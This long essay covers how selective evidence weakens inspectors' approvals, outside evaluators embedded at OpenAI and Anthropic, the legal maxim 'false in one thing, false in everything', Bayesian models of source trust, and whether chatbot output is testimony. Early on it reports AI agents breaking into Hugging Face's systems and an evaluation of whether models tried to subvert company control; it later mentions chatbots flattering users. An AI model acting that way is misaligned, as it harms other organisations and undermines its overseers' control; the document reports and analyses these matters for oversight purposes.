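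Suppose an inspector who sees all the evidence approves 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones, so her approval has a likelihood ratio of 9. If there is a 30% chance that the company shows her only favourable evidence, and she then always approves, she will approve 93% of true claims and 37% of false ones. The ratio falls to about 2.5. An unfavourable verdict keeps its full weight, because she reaches one only when she has seen all the evidence.

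An investigation at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, came close to this problem. In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Redwood Research and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* recounts that they needed six days over three visits, and that they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. They stood by their findings, but admitted that a worry had influenced how they wrote and edited the report. They feared that developers might stop inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. Even unpaid inspectors have a reason to go easy on a company if they need its permission to return.

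### Evaluators inside the laboratories

In September 2026 Amodei promised to embed outside evaluators at Anthropic, with access like an employee's and the right to publish their main findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match the commitment. Two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports.

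On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR researchers now had company computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of its own risk teams. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. METR is the only evaluator with these terms. Groups at the lowest of Anthropic's three levels of access, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need Anthropic's approval before they publish.

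Independence is a problem for some of the others. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and pays for the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that the two firms already run a joint business group. In an open letter, evaluators have argued against having other significant business with the laboratory under review. Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three people who, it said, had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them told CNBC, in *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), that they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, and outsiders cannot settle it. Either way, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an evaluator.

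The first large result appeared on 5 November in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR looked for the faster progress that such work should produce and did not regrade the tasks behind the 26%. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it. It based this estimate partly on a combined benchmark score for Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR attributed most of the present speed-up to AI, with considerable uncertainty.

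METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It reported that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep out information that could speed up other developers. Anthropic could redact anything non-public, a much broader power than it described in October, perhaps because the project had begun months earlier.

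Readers therefore have to take much of the verdict on trust, and they have some reason to. Mowshowitz observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, so it does not seem to have simply found what it was looking for. METR also reported that its view of possible bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information. This suggests care, but it is also a reason for caution, because readers of the public version have less information than METR had when it changed its mind.

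OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people at OpenAI for four months. Apollo had argued in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that evaluators should test developers' specific safety claims and report the results publicly. It will examine four such claims at OpenAI, including the claim that models have not tried to subvert the company's control during internal use. It is harder to answer a claim this specific with a vague verdict.

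Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Readers can then interpret OpenAI's silence, because they will know it had the chance to confirm the information.

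All these arrangements are voluntary, as is the accord that Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies signed at the White House in September. In Illinois, SB 315 requires audits from 2028. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a cold war playbook*, Anthropic backed the bill, and Amodei now wants compulsory testing by qualified third parties and a government agency that can block dangerous models. Compulsory audits remove the need to guess why a developer declined one. Auditors who could also demand documents would depend less on a company's goodwill. Mowshowitz supports a proposal that Congress use this power now by subpoenaing Anthropic. Members of Congress could then compare the public version of METR's assessment with the roughly 100 pages METR originally submitted, and judge whether the redactions hid only what rivals could use.

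## If a source is false in one thing, should everything it says be doubted?

When the UN Security Council learned that the documents about uranium from Niger were not authentic, its members had to decide how much to doubt the rest of the evidence about Iraq. A member who literally applied the legal maxim *falsus in uno, falsus in omnibus* ("false in one thing, false in everything") would have rejected the whole American case, including true claims, such as that Iraq had earlier used chemical weapons.

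### From a command to a caution

The maxim appears in English treason trials of the late seventeenth century, some of which depended on informers who had invented a Catholic plot against the king. George Fisher writes in *The Jury's Rise As Lie Detector* (1997) that the rule was originally mandatory. Jurors who found that a witness had lied on one point had to reject the rest of his evidence.

An American appeal court explained the reasoning in a nineteenth-century assault case. The only direct evidence came from Mary Rittenhouse, and the trial judge told the jurors they could reject the parts of her testimony they disbelieved and act on the rest. The appeal court ordered a new trial. Convicted perjurers could not testify at all, and the court saw no difference between a witness whom an earlier jury had convicted and one whom the present jury had just caught lying. Jurors who were sure a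 witness was corrupt therefore had to ignore everything she said, even the parts they believed. The court made an exception for honest mistakes, which cast doubt on a witness's memory but not her integrity.

By the early nineteenth century, English judges were telling juries they could reject all of a liar's evidence but did not have to. In *Rex v. Teal* (1809), Lord Ellenborough argued that someone who has sworn falsely about one fact may still take an oath seriously on another occasion.

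John Henry Wigmore, a leading American scholar of evidence law, thought the maxim worthless in any version. He considered it unnecessary at best, since jurors already know they may disbelieve any witness, and otherwise "absolutely false as a maxim of life". He also thought it did harm, because lawyers used it to demand new trials over trivial points. In *Kadia v. Gonzales* (2007), Judge Richard Posner called the doctrine discredited and blamed it on primitive psychology. Witnesses fumble, misspeak and exaggerate, and he thought few trials would reach a judgment if every slip discredited everything else a witness said.

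Posner's complaint is about innocent mistakes, and he agreed that some slips show that a witness is a liar, so his argument leaves room for a narrower rule about deliberate lies. Judge Lance Ito used such a rule at O. J. Simpson's murder trial in 1995, when he told the jurors to distrust the other evidence of any witness who had been wilfully false in one material part. This mattered for the detective Mark Fuhrman, who had testified to finding a bloody glove at Simpson's house. Fuhrman had denied on oath that he had used a racial slur in the previous ten years, and recordings proved otherwise. The lie was relevant to whether the jurors could take his word for where he found the glove, though not to how good his eyesight was.

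In *Nasar Ali vs The State Of Uttar Pradesh* (1957), the Supreme Court of India upheld a conviction based on testimony that the courts had partly disbelieved. Three eyewitnesses said that Nasar Ali had stabbed a man named Sabir during a quarrel, with a knife that a butcher, Qudrat Ullah, had handed him. The courts did not believe the part about Ullah, who had no quarrel with Sabir and had taken Sabir to hospital, then gone straight to the police. Nasar Ali argued that if the witnesses had lied about Ullah, the court should not convict him on their word either. The court replied that the maxim "false in one thing, false in everything" is "merely a rule of caution", so judges may disregard such testimony but need not.

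Indian judges often describe sorting the true parts of a witness's testimony from the false as separating the grain from the chaff. They can do this only if they have evidence besides the witness's word. In Nasar Ali's case they had a little. Sabir's younger brother did not claim to have seen the stabbing, but he said that he had heard the two men quarrelling and later saw Nasar Ali running away. Without such evidence, a judge who accepts the plausible parts of a liar's story is relying mostly on what he already believed.

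Courts have therefore used the same Latin words for different rules. Some courts required jurors to reject the rest of a witness's testimony, and others only allowed them to. The rule may apply to any false statement or only to deliberate ones, and sometimes only to *material* ones, meaning those that could affect the outcome of the case.

### Two asylum seekers

The choice of rule matters most when a witness's only evidence is her own word, as is the case for many asylum seekers. In *Li v. Holder* (2013), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, considered two claims by Enying Li, a Chinese citizen. She said that she had been forced to have an abortion, and that police had later arrested and beaten her for attending a church that met in private homes. An immigration judge found two contradictions in her account of the church. She said she had applied for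 a passport partly because of trouble with the police over the church, but she had applied before the arrest. She also said she was unbaptised because newcomers had to wait six to twelve months, although she had attended for nineteen. Neither contradiction concerned the abortion, but the immigration authorities rejected both claims.

The court upheld their decision by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that the same person had told both stories and had offered no other evidence for either. If judges had to consider each claim separately, applicants would make as many claims as possible, and someone who had lied in three of them could still win with a fourth. The majority also said that judges don't have to use the maxim, and that they may use it only against a witness who has deliberately lied about something material, and not against facts that don't depend on the witness's honesty.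 For example, if an applicant lied about her religion but everyone agrees that she has two American-born children, the lie has no bearing on what China's one-child policy would mean for her.

Judge Morgan Christen objected in her dissent that no court would now decide whether the abortion had happened. Refugees often flee without documents, and immigration cases took an average of 580 days, so inconsistencies were to be expected. She preferred the approach of another appeals court in *Siewe v. Gonzales* (2007), which listed situations where the maxim should not, or might not, apply: independently corroborated evidence, forged papers that helped someone escape persecution, lies about side issues, false statements in an airport interview, and fake documents that the applicant had no reason to suspect.

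The majority stated its rule more carefully than it applied it. The immigration judge had found contradictions, but the majority cited no separate finding that Li meant to deceive anyone. When asked about her passport, she gave one date, corrected it to another and said it had been a long time, which sounds at least as much like confusion as lying. The worry about people who make many claims is a reason to deter lying, but it is not evidence about whether Li had an abortion against her will.

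*Li* still stands, although the case fell under older rules. Congress replaced those rules in the REAL ID Act of 2005, and in 2021 a larger panel of the court ruled that judges must weigh all the circumstances rather than follow a fixed rule about inconsistencies. In *Ani v. Bondi* (2025), the Ninth Circuit held that the maxim had survived both changes. Daniel Ani said that Nigerian police had attacked and detained him for supporting a separatist movement. The immigration judge found much of this believable and consistent, but she also found that he had entered a sham marriage to stay in the United States, paid about $6,000 for it, and then denied it in court. She therefore refused to believe the rest of his account. She did consider a Nigerian newspaper article about his escape from the police, which did not depend on his word, but found it insufficient. The Ninth Circuit accepted her decision,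 while repeating that a careless error about a minor detail would not have been enough.

The Ninth Circuit has since used the maxim again in unpublished decisions, including *Longcai Chen v. Todd Blanche* (2026), about a man who had lied in a visa application. In June 2026 it cited *Ani* in rejecting another Chinese applicant's petition. The court had earlier limited the maxim in *Shouchen Yang v. Loretta E. Lynch*, which forbids the Board of Immigration Appeals to use it as a reason for refusing to reopen a case.

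### What one falsehood shows

Probability can show how far a single falsehood should reduce trust. Suppose a reliable source answers 95% of yes-or-no questions correctly and an unreliable one only 50%. A listener thinks there is an 80% chance her source is reliable. Before she checks anything, she should expect 86% of its claims to be true (80% of 95%, plus 20% of 50%).

She then checks one claim and finds it false. An unreliable source makes a false claim 50% of the time, ten times as often as a reliable source, which does so 5% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the odds that her source is reliable fall from 4:1 to 4:10, or from 80% to 29%. The chance that its next claim is true falls to 63%.

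| What she has checked | Chance that the source is reliable | Chance that the next claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% | 86% |
| One falsehood | 29% | 63% |
| Two falsehoods | 4% | 52% |
| Nine truths | 99.9% | 95% |
| Nine truths and one falsehood | 99% | 95% |

A falsehood that would ruin trust in a stranger does little damage to trust in a source with nine successes. A reliable source is 1.9 times as likely as an unreliable one to produce each success, so nine of them multiply the odds that the source is reliable by more than 300. One falsehood divides those odds by 10, which still leaves them more than 30 times as high as they started, whether the falsehood comes first or last. This holds only if the nine successes are a fair sample, since a careful deceiver could have produced them by lying only where nobody would look.

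The 95% in the last row also depends on assuming only two kinds of source. A listener who began by thinking every accuracy from 0% to 100% equally likely would, after the same ten checks, give the next claim an 83% chance of being true. That is still far above the 33% she would give it if she had checked only one claim and found it false.

These figures never justify the conclusion that a source is "false in everything". In them, even an unreliable source is right half the time, so further falsehoods push the chance that its next claim is true towards 50%, but never below. A source that was always wrong would be as useful as one that was always right, because the listener could believe the opposite of what it said.

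The next claim may also be on a different subject. Suppose the source said something false about medicine and is now talking about football. If there is an even chance that the same trait, such as carelessness, affects its claims on both subjects, the probability that the football claim is true is halfway between 63% and 86%, or about 74%.

Finding that one of a source's claims is false should therefore lower trust in its other claims. How much depends on how much more often an unreliable source would make such a false claim than a reliable one, how good the source's record is, and how likely the same weakness is to affect the other claims. It should not lower trust in evidence that doesn't rely on the source's word. The old mandatory rule made no allowance for any of this, and the permissive rule lets a juror consider it but provides no guidance on how to do so.

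### When the falsehood is a lie

Everyone makes mistakes, but honest people seldom tell serious lies under oath. Suppose an honest witness tells such a lie in one statement out of 1,000, and a dishonest witness in one out of 5. Any given statement is then 200 times as likely to be a serious lie if the witness is dishonest. A juror who was 80% sure that the witness was honest should be only 2% sure after one proven lie. Counting nine earlier true statements as well would raise that to just 13%, because a dishonest witness also tells the truth most of the time.

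Even so, Lord Ellenborough was right that a liar does not lie about everything. A dishonest witness of this kind tells the truth in four statements out of five, so if the juror knew nothing about when he lies, she should still think his next statement about 80% likely to be true.

But witnesses in a trial or an asylum hearing usually have the most reason to lie about the things that matter most to the case. If a witness would make a statement whether or not it was true, the juror can learn nothing from it. The maxim nearly holds when a witness has lied deliberately, he has the same motive to lie in the rest of his story, and nobody else can confirm it.

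However, it is a reason only to disregard the story, not to conclude that the story is false. Disregarding the story leaves the odds as they were before we heard it. Reports from Nigeria may make it likely that police would persecute someone in Ani's position, and his sham marriage does not make those reports less accurate.

A lie to immigration officials also doesn't always distinguish false refugees from real ones, because someone who truly fears going home has a strong reason to try every way of staying. Suppose 20% of genuine refugees and 40% of other applicants would arrange a sham marriage if they had the chance. Discovering one would only halve the odds that an applicant was genuine, so a judge who had been 80% sure should still be 67% sure. Judges who treat such a lie as decisive seem to assume that genuine refugees almost never tell one, and neither *Li* nor *Ani* gives figures to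 show this.

### Should an unlikely report lower trust in its source?

The listener in these examples knew that the source had said something false. More often, she hears a claim that merely sounds unlikely, and she can't check it. The claim might be true, or it might be a sign that the source is unreliable.

Bovens and Hartmann, who devised the case of the butler's jacket, also built a simple model of this problem. In their model, a reliable source always reports the truth, and an unreliable one answers at random. Let *h* be the probability of the claim before anyone reports it, *r* the probability that the source is reliable, and *a* the probability that an unreliable source would make this claim whether or not it was true. After the report,

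chance that the source is reliable = h × r / (h × r + a × (1 − r))

Suppose a neighbour says that the mayor has resigned. Before hearing this, the listener thought there was a 10% chance that he had, and she was 80% sure that her neighbour was reliable. An unreliable neighbour would say it half the time, whether or not it was true. In 1,000 such situations, the mayor has resigned in 100. A reliable neighbour reports it in 80 of those, and an unreliable one in 10. The mayor is still in office in the other 900. Only an unreliable neighbour would say that he had resigned, and this happens in 90 of them. The listener therefore hears the report in 180 situations. It is true in 90 of them, and the neighbour is reliable in 80.

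So her belief in the resignation should rise from 10% to 50%, while her trust in the neighbour should fall from 80% to 44%. Both changes follow from the same report, although they may seem to conflict. Her lower trust already reflects how unlikely the claim was. If she uses the 44% figure to judge the report again from the beginning, she will count that unlikeliness twice and put the probability of the resignation too low, at 22%.

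Suppose a second neighbour, equally reliable and independent, says the same. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, the probability of the resignation rises to 90%, and trust in the first neighbour returns to its original 80%. A third such report raises that trust to 88%.

McGrew (2025), in *Low Prior Probability and Witness Reliability*, agrees that an improbable report can lower a witness's credibility and still be strong evidence for what he says. She also agrees that independent witnesses who support his report can "give back" the credibility he lost. But she argues that some very improbable reports should not lower his credibility at all, such as a report of a fair lottery's result, which is improbable only because it is so specific.

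Suppose a newspaper reports that ticket 47,316 has won a lottery with 100,000 tickets. Before the report, the chance that this ticket had won was 1 in 100,000. If the paper is right 99% of the time, and its misprints are equally likely to be any of the wrong numbers, the chance that it will print 47,316 is also 1 in 100,000. The chance is the same for a careless paper that is right half the time. The report therefore provides no evidence about whether the paper is careful or careless, and a reader who believes the paper is right 99% of the time should be 99% confident in the number.

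It would be different if a man said that his own ticket had won, because a liar is much more likely to name his own ticket than someone else's. In Bovens and Hartmann's formula, trust falls when *h*, the probability of the claim before the report, is smaller than *a*, the probability that an unreliable source would make it. A listener who doubts a surprising report should therefore ask whether an unreliable source would have had any particular reason to make it, since surprise alone does not justify the doubt.

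### What the models leave unsolved

In the Bovens-Hartmann model, a reliable source never makes a mistake, so one proven falsehood reduces trust in a source to zero, and no number of later truths can restore it. The model therefore implies the strictest form of the maxim. The earlier calculation avoided this result only because it allowed reliable sources to be wrong 5% of the time.

The philosopher Erik Olsson's model is less strict. Its listener considers every accuracy from 0% to 100% and gives each a probability. When a source says something she thinks likely, she gives more weight to higher accuracies, and when it says something she thinks unlikely, she gives more weight to lower ones. If the weighted average falls below 50%, she treats the source's claims as evidence for the opposite. If the average is 30%, for example, a claim she thought 50% likely drops to 30% when the source asserts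 it. A buyer might react this way to a used-car dealer's praise, whereas Bovens and Hartmann's listener would merely ignore it.

Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, tested both models in a simulation where they knew the truth. A source made ten reports about one claim, and a simulated listener revised her trust in the source and her belief in the claim after each report. They varied the source's true accuracy in steps of five percentage points and ran each combination of settings 1,000 times. For comparison, they included a listener who kept the source's reliability fixed at about two-thirds.

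The listeners who revised their trust formed beliefs that were hardly more accurate than those of the listener who didn't. None of them coped with a consistent liar, even though Olsson's model allows for such a source. If a listener begins with some trust, the first lie makes her believe the falsehood a little more. The next lie agrees with what she believes, so she trusts the liar more. After ten lies, she is convinced that the falsehood is true and that the liar is honest.

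Olsson's listener did better when she knew in advance how often such claims are true, especially when they were almost always true or almost always false. But she still could not recognise a liar in many settings. When the source was reliable, knowing one of these extreme rates sometimes made her beliefs less accurate, because she relied on the rate so heavily that she nearly ignored the source's reports.

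Merdes and colleagues also found that if a listener revises her trust in a source after each report and uses the revised figure to judge the next, the order of the reports can change her conclusion, which seems irrational. She can avoid this by considering all the reports together, but then her final belief in the claim depends on her initial trust and not on her revised trust. The researchers conclude that neither model lets a listener work out a source's reliability without a record of its past successes and failures.

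A listener has good reason to be much more cautious about distrusting a source over a surprising claim than over one that has been checked and found false. A claim surprises her when it conflicts with her own opinions, which may be wrong. If they are, she will lose trust in the people best placed to correct her.

### How people revise their trust

Whether or not they should, people trust a source less after it makes a claim they don't expect. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) found this in a series of experiments reported in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*. Participants read short texts, such as one in which Michael, either a clinical nurse specialist or a drug addict, recommends either plenty to drink or valium for a severe cough. In one experiment, 131 people rated the reliability of such speakers from 0 to 10 before and after reading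 their claims. Expected claims raised the ratings by about 0.5 points on average, and unexpected ones lowered them by 1.1.

When the researchers repeated this with 79 people from an online job site, expected claims had about the same effect as before. The drop after unexpected claims was only 0.2 points, too small to distinguish from no effect. The evidence that a surprising claim lowers trust in the speaker is therefore weaker than the first experiment suggested.

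In other experiments, participants found a claim more convincing when a reliable speaker supported it, but less convincing when an unreliable speaker supported it than when no speaker did. Ratings dropped by 0.7 points in the first sample and 1.7 in the second. Collins and colleagues take this as support for Olsson's model, in which a bad enough source is evidence for the opposite of what it says. But participants who heard that a drug addict recommends valium may instead have lowered their ratings because they wondered why no doctor was recommending it.

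The last experiment came close to testing the maxim. Its 416 participants read about a speaker who said something expected or unexpected, and then made a second claim that was neither. For example, Michael might recommend valium for a cough and later say that a new medicine prevents heart attacks. The second claim scored about 0.6 points higher after an expected remark than after an unexpected one, although nobody had asked the participants to think about reliability. So people let one claim affect their view of another, even when they don't know that the first was false. If both sides in a political dispute do this, each will find the other less credible every time they disagree, and will learn less from them.

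Agreement from other people can restore lost trust in a source, as Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2018) observed in *Partial source dependence and reliability revision*. They told 100 participants that an economist was certain the British stock market would crash within six months. The participants had thought this only 29% likely on average, and their trust in the economist fell. When a second and then a third economist made the same prediction, trust in the first recovered, although he had said nothing more. In a similar scenario, biologists predicted a likely event, the growth of Norway's salmon population, and trust in them hardly changed.

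The participants then learned that all three economists had studied at the same school and used the same models. When the school had a bad reputation, average belief in the crash fell from 65% to 32%, and trust in the economists fell from 62% to 34%. But a bad school would be a reason to doubt even one economist, so the version with an excellent school better tests whether people notice that the economists aren't independent. In that version, belief in the crash fell to 55%. The participants seem to have understood that three experts with the same training provide weaker evidence than three with different training, though the study used only two scenarios and Madsen and colleagues call it exploratory.

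### Newspapers and other mixed sources

The novelist Michael Crichton thought that readers forgive newspapers too easily. In his 2002 speech *Why Speculate?*, he described a reader who sees that a journalist has completely misunderstood a subject the reader knows well, perhaps even confusing cause and effect. The reader then turns the page and believes what the same paper says about foreign affairs. Crichton called this "Gell-Mann amnesia" because he had once discussed it with the physicist Murray Gell-Mann, and he joked that a famous name would make the effect sound more important. He contrasted it with the courts, where a witness who is false in one thing may be doubted in everything (*falsus in uno*).

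Crichton is right that the reader should not forget the error. But the science correspondent and the foreign correspondent are different people who share an employer, editors and deadlines. If there is an even chance that the fault lies in what they share, the figure of 74% from the earlier example is a better guide than 63%, and either would leave the foreign reporting far from worthless. The type of error also matters. Physics experiments are difficult to understand, so a journalist's mistake about one is little evidence that the paper gets football scores wrong.

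A reader could learn more about a newspaper's accuracy by asking friends. If a doctor, a lawyer and an engineer all find that the paper regularly garbles their own subjects, the fault probably lies with the paper as a whole, and the reader should expect it to garble foreign affairs as well. Each friend can check one part of the paper, and together they can estimate how accurate the rest is.

In *Bounded Distrust* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander discusses sources that mislead on purpose. He argues that even biased news outlets and experts usually keep to certain limits, and that a reader who knows these limits can learn a good deal from people she doesn't trust. A liberal who despises Fox News can still believe it when it reports a mass shooting, because the channel may slant a story but would not invent an event like that. She has much less reason to accept its view of who is to blame.

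The reader needs a separate likelihood ratio for each kind of claim. Suppose a channel would report a shooting in 99% of cases where one had happened and in 0.01% of cases where none had. Its report would be 9,900 times as likely if the shooting had happened as if it hadn't, so the ratio is 9,900. Suppose the channel also blames its political opponents after 90% of the shootings for which they bear some blame and after 80% of those for which they bear none. The ratio for that claim is about 1.1. A single level of trust in the channel would be badly wrong for both kinds of claim.

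Bounded distrust is harder to apply than it sounds, because the limits on what a biased source will lie about are unwritten and readers have to learn them from experience. Someone who misjudges them will either believe too much or, after one disappointment, believe nothing. Biased sources tend to avoid lies that are likely to be exposed. If a channel invented a shooting, rival reporters could discover that there were no victims, but they can't settle by observation who deserves the blame for a real one. A reader can therefore rely on a biased source mainly for claims that somebody else could check.

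### When critics treat a body of evidence as one witness

Deniers of well-documented history use the maxim in a way none of the courts allowed. *A crank's favorite gambit*, a post by the surgeon David Gorski on the blog Respectful Insolence, quotes a Holocaust denier who cites the Latin words and calls them as valid now as in Roman times. His example is the false story that the Nazis mass-produced soap from the bodies of murdered Jews, and he invites readers to doubt everything said about the Holocaust by anyone who ever repeated it. Other deniers do the same with an impostor who pretended to be a survivor, or with a real survivor who got a detail wrong.

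Creationists likewise cite Piltdown Man, a forged skull that some scientists once accepted as a human ancestor, as grounds for rejecting evolution. Gorski points out that scientists themselves exposed the forgery. He accepts that the maxim is useful in court, where a lawyer questions one witness at a time, but argues that science does not rely on a single witness. Many separate lines of evidence support a well-established theory, so discarding a false one removes only the support it provided.

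A claim supported by many independent pieces of evidence can remain well supported when one of them proves false. Suppose ten independent pieces of evidence each multiply the odds of a historical event by 10. Together they multiply the odds by 10 billion. If one turns out to be a forgery, the other nine still multiply them by a billion. The Holocaust is far better attested than that, by German documents, perpetrators' confessions, population records, the remains of the camps and the testimony of thousands of survivors. An impostor's lie changes none of this evidence.

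When a scientist invents data for one paper, his colleagues have good reason to distrust his other papers until they have checked them. One forgery would cast similar doubt on the other evidence for the Holocaust if the same person had produced it all. But the evidence came from many people. To doubt all of it because someone forged one piece, a denier has to suppose that the pieces are not independent, and that a single conspiracy included the survivors, the perpetrators who confessed, the clerks who kept the records and the prosecutors of several countries, some of them enemies. A man who lied about having been in a camp is no evidence of such a conspiracy, since he could have lied without anyone's help.

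## Does an AI system give testimony, or is it an instrument?

When a witness says something false, a judge wants to know whether the witness lied or made a mistake, but nobody asks this about a thermometer that reads two degrees too high. AI systems fall somewhere between a witness and a thermometer. Suppose a woman with rheumatoid arthritis asks a chatbot how often to take her 10 mg of methotrexate, and it answers "once a day". The right answer is once a week, and patients have died after taking the drug daily by mistake.

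If a pharmacist had told her this, she would have been trusting someone who is responsible for the advice and could lose their licence over it. She trusts a thermometer only because somebody has tested it. The chatbot's answer reads like a pharmacist's, but it is unclear whether she should judge it as she would a pharmacist's advice, a thermometer reading, or a recording of other people's advice, and philosophers have defended each view.

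### An instrument that people have tested

Testing an instrument takes more than one comparison. *Can Artificial Entities Assert?* (Freiman and Miller, 2020) retells Hasok Chang's history of the thermometer, in which water and mercury thermometers agreed at 0 and 100 degrees but gave different readings in the same lukewarm bath. Scientists used theories about the cause of the differences to bring the readings closer together, and then used the best thermometers to develop the next generation of them.

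Nobody can follow a large computer simulation step by step. In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) argue that scientists may still believe its results if the simulation is reliable, a view they call *computational reliabilism*. It builds on Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. In Goldman's example, someone who gets a good espresso can expect another tomorrow only if the machine is reliable. His theory doesn't require the believer to know that the process is reliable, but Durán and Formanek require a researcher who relies on a method to be able to give reasons for trusting it. Those reasons may rest on further methods, and Durán and Formanek admit that they can't say where this chain ends.

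Durán and Formanek list four grounds for calling a simulation reliable. Programmers can verify that the code solves its equations correctly, and validate the results against measurements. Researchers can check whether differently built models give the same result, as one team did with two simulations of a flu epidemic. They can look at past successes and failures. They can also consult experts, though Durán and Formanek consider expert knowledge weak on its own. Agreement between language models is weaker support than agreement between differently built simulations, since language models often share mistakes.

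A language model also has no equations about medicine that its code is supposed to solve. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, therefore widens the theory for machine learning to include the scientific practices around an algorithm and the judgment of the research community, as well as the algorithm's technical performance. He insists that high accuracy isn't enough. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network to sort ID photographs into criminals and non-criminals with about 95% accuracy. When they assigned the labels at random, accuracy fell to 48%, so the network had found some real pattern in the photographs. Durán denies that this justifies believing that a person is a criminal. He points out that researchers can manufacture accuracy by choosing the data and settings, and that Ptolemy's mistaken model of the planets also predicted well.

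Arithmetic supports his conclusion better than Ptolemy does. The 95% figure described how the network performed on the photographs, about 40% of which showed people wanted for or convicted of crimes. Suppose that only 1% of a city's people are criminals, and that the network errs 5% of the time with criminals and others alike. Among 10,000 people, it will flag 95 of the 100 criminals and 495 of the 9,900 others, so only 16% of the people it flags will be criminals.

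Chatbots are useful largely because they will answer almost any question and argue for their answers, but this also makes them unlike thermometers. A thermometer measures one quantity over a known range, and its reading doesn't depend on what anyone hopes to hear. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* that chatbots may flatter users and confirm their biases. The woman may get a different answer if she mentions that her sister takes methotrexate every day. Someone who regards chatbots as instruments can reply that testers should measure this effect by asking the same question with and without that detail. That seems right, but testers then have to sample the ways people ask questions as well as the topics they ask about.

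### A speaker or an authority

The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue in *Going Whole Hog* (2025) that advanced language models have beliefs, knowledge and intentions. They start from the observation that ChatGPT answers questions and makes suggestions, and they take these descriptions literally. They then reason in steps, for example that answering a question implies knowing something, and that knowing something implies believing it. They think it is a mistake to start from how a language model computes its next word. They also argue that invented facts and bad reasoning don't refute their view, because people make mistakes too.

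Cappelen and Dever's argument depends heavily on its first step, that a chatbot answers questions. A pocket calculator also "answers" sums, but few people would conclude that it believes 7 × 8 is 56. Cappelen and Dever can reply that a chatbot does much more than a calculator, but then their conclusion is supported by the range of its behaviour rather than by the word "answer".

Rico Hauswald's *Artificial Epistemic Authorities* (2025) argues that AI systems can count as authorities even if they don't have minds. It argues that the usual account of authority is too narrow. On that account, an authority is an expert who deliberately passes on her beliefs to laypeople through testimony, which would rule out anything without beliefs or intentions.

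The problem with treating a chatbot as a speaker is that nobody can hold it accountable for what it says. Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue in *AI assertion* that an entity can assert something only if its outputs have the function of describing how things are and those who deal with it can sanction it. Models that have only learned to predict text fail the first condition. Further training for correctness may give their outputs a descriptive function, but the models still fail the second condition.

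This matters most on the assurance view, which relies on the speaker taking responsibility for her claim. The woman can complain to the chatbot, and it will probably apologise, but apologising has no consequences for it. The developer might retrain it to prevent the next error, but this is more like repairing a thermometer than striking a pharmacist off the register.

*Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* poses a dilemma: either chatbots do not speak, or people need a broader notion of responsibility. Marsili, in *Rethinking Assertion in the Age of AI*, prefers to say that AI output meets different definitions of assertion to different degrees. This explains why people's intuitions conflict, but it doesn't help the woman, because the feature of assertion she needs is that somebody answers for the claim. Hauswald's account avoids the problem, since an authority in his sense need not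 assure anyone of anything. But she would then need evidence that the chatbot knows much more about drugs than she does, and that evidence would have to come from tests and track records, as it would for an instrument.

### An imitation of a speaker, or a relay

Freiman and Miller call the output of talking machines *quasi-testimony*. They accept that it can work like testimony under some conditions, but say that machines differ from people in four ways: they are never playful, they keep to scripts written for particular settings, they make different errors (a tiny slip in the input can cause a huge one in the output), and they have no moral worth. The first two differences no longer hold, since chatbots now write limericks and switch from tax law to cookery. Freiman (2024) has since adopted a separate concept, "AI-testimony", for statements that a machine produces with no other human directly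 involved and that strike the listener as similar to a human's.

In *Real and Fake Testimony*, Elizabeth Fricker (2023) calls the output of Siri, Alexa and ChatGPT "fake testimony" because it imitates an intentional act of communication without being one. (She is not the Fricker who wrote about testimonial injustice.) She returned to the contrast with human testimony in a 2025 article. Fake testimony can still inform people. Freiman and Miller quote her earlier example of a passenger who learns that a machine is announcing the departure times. He has as much reason to believe them as before, because the announcement relays what somebody knows. In *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, Mallory (2023) also argues that people can learn about the world from chatbots. He thinks a chatbot's sentences are literally meaningless, but users can still learn from them by treating them as meaningful in a kind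 of make-believe.

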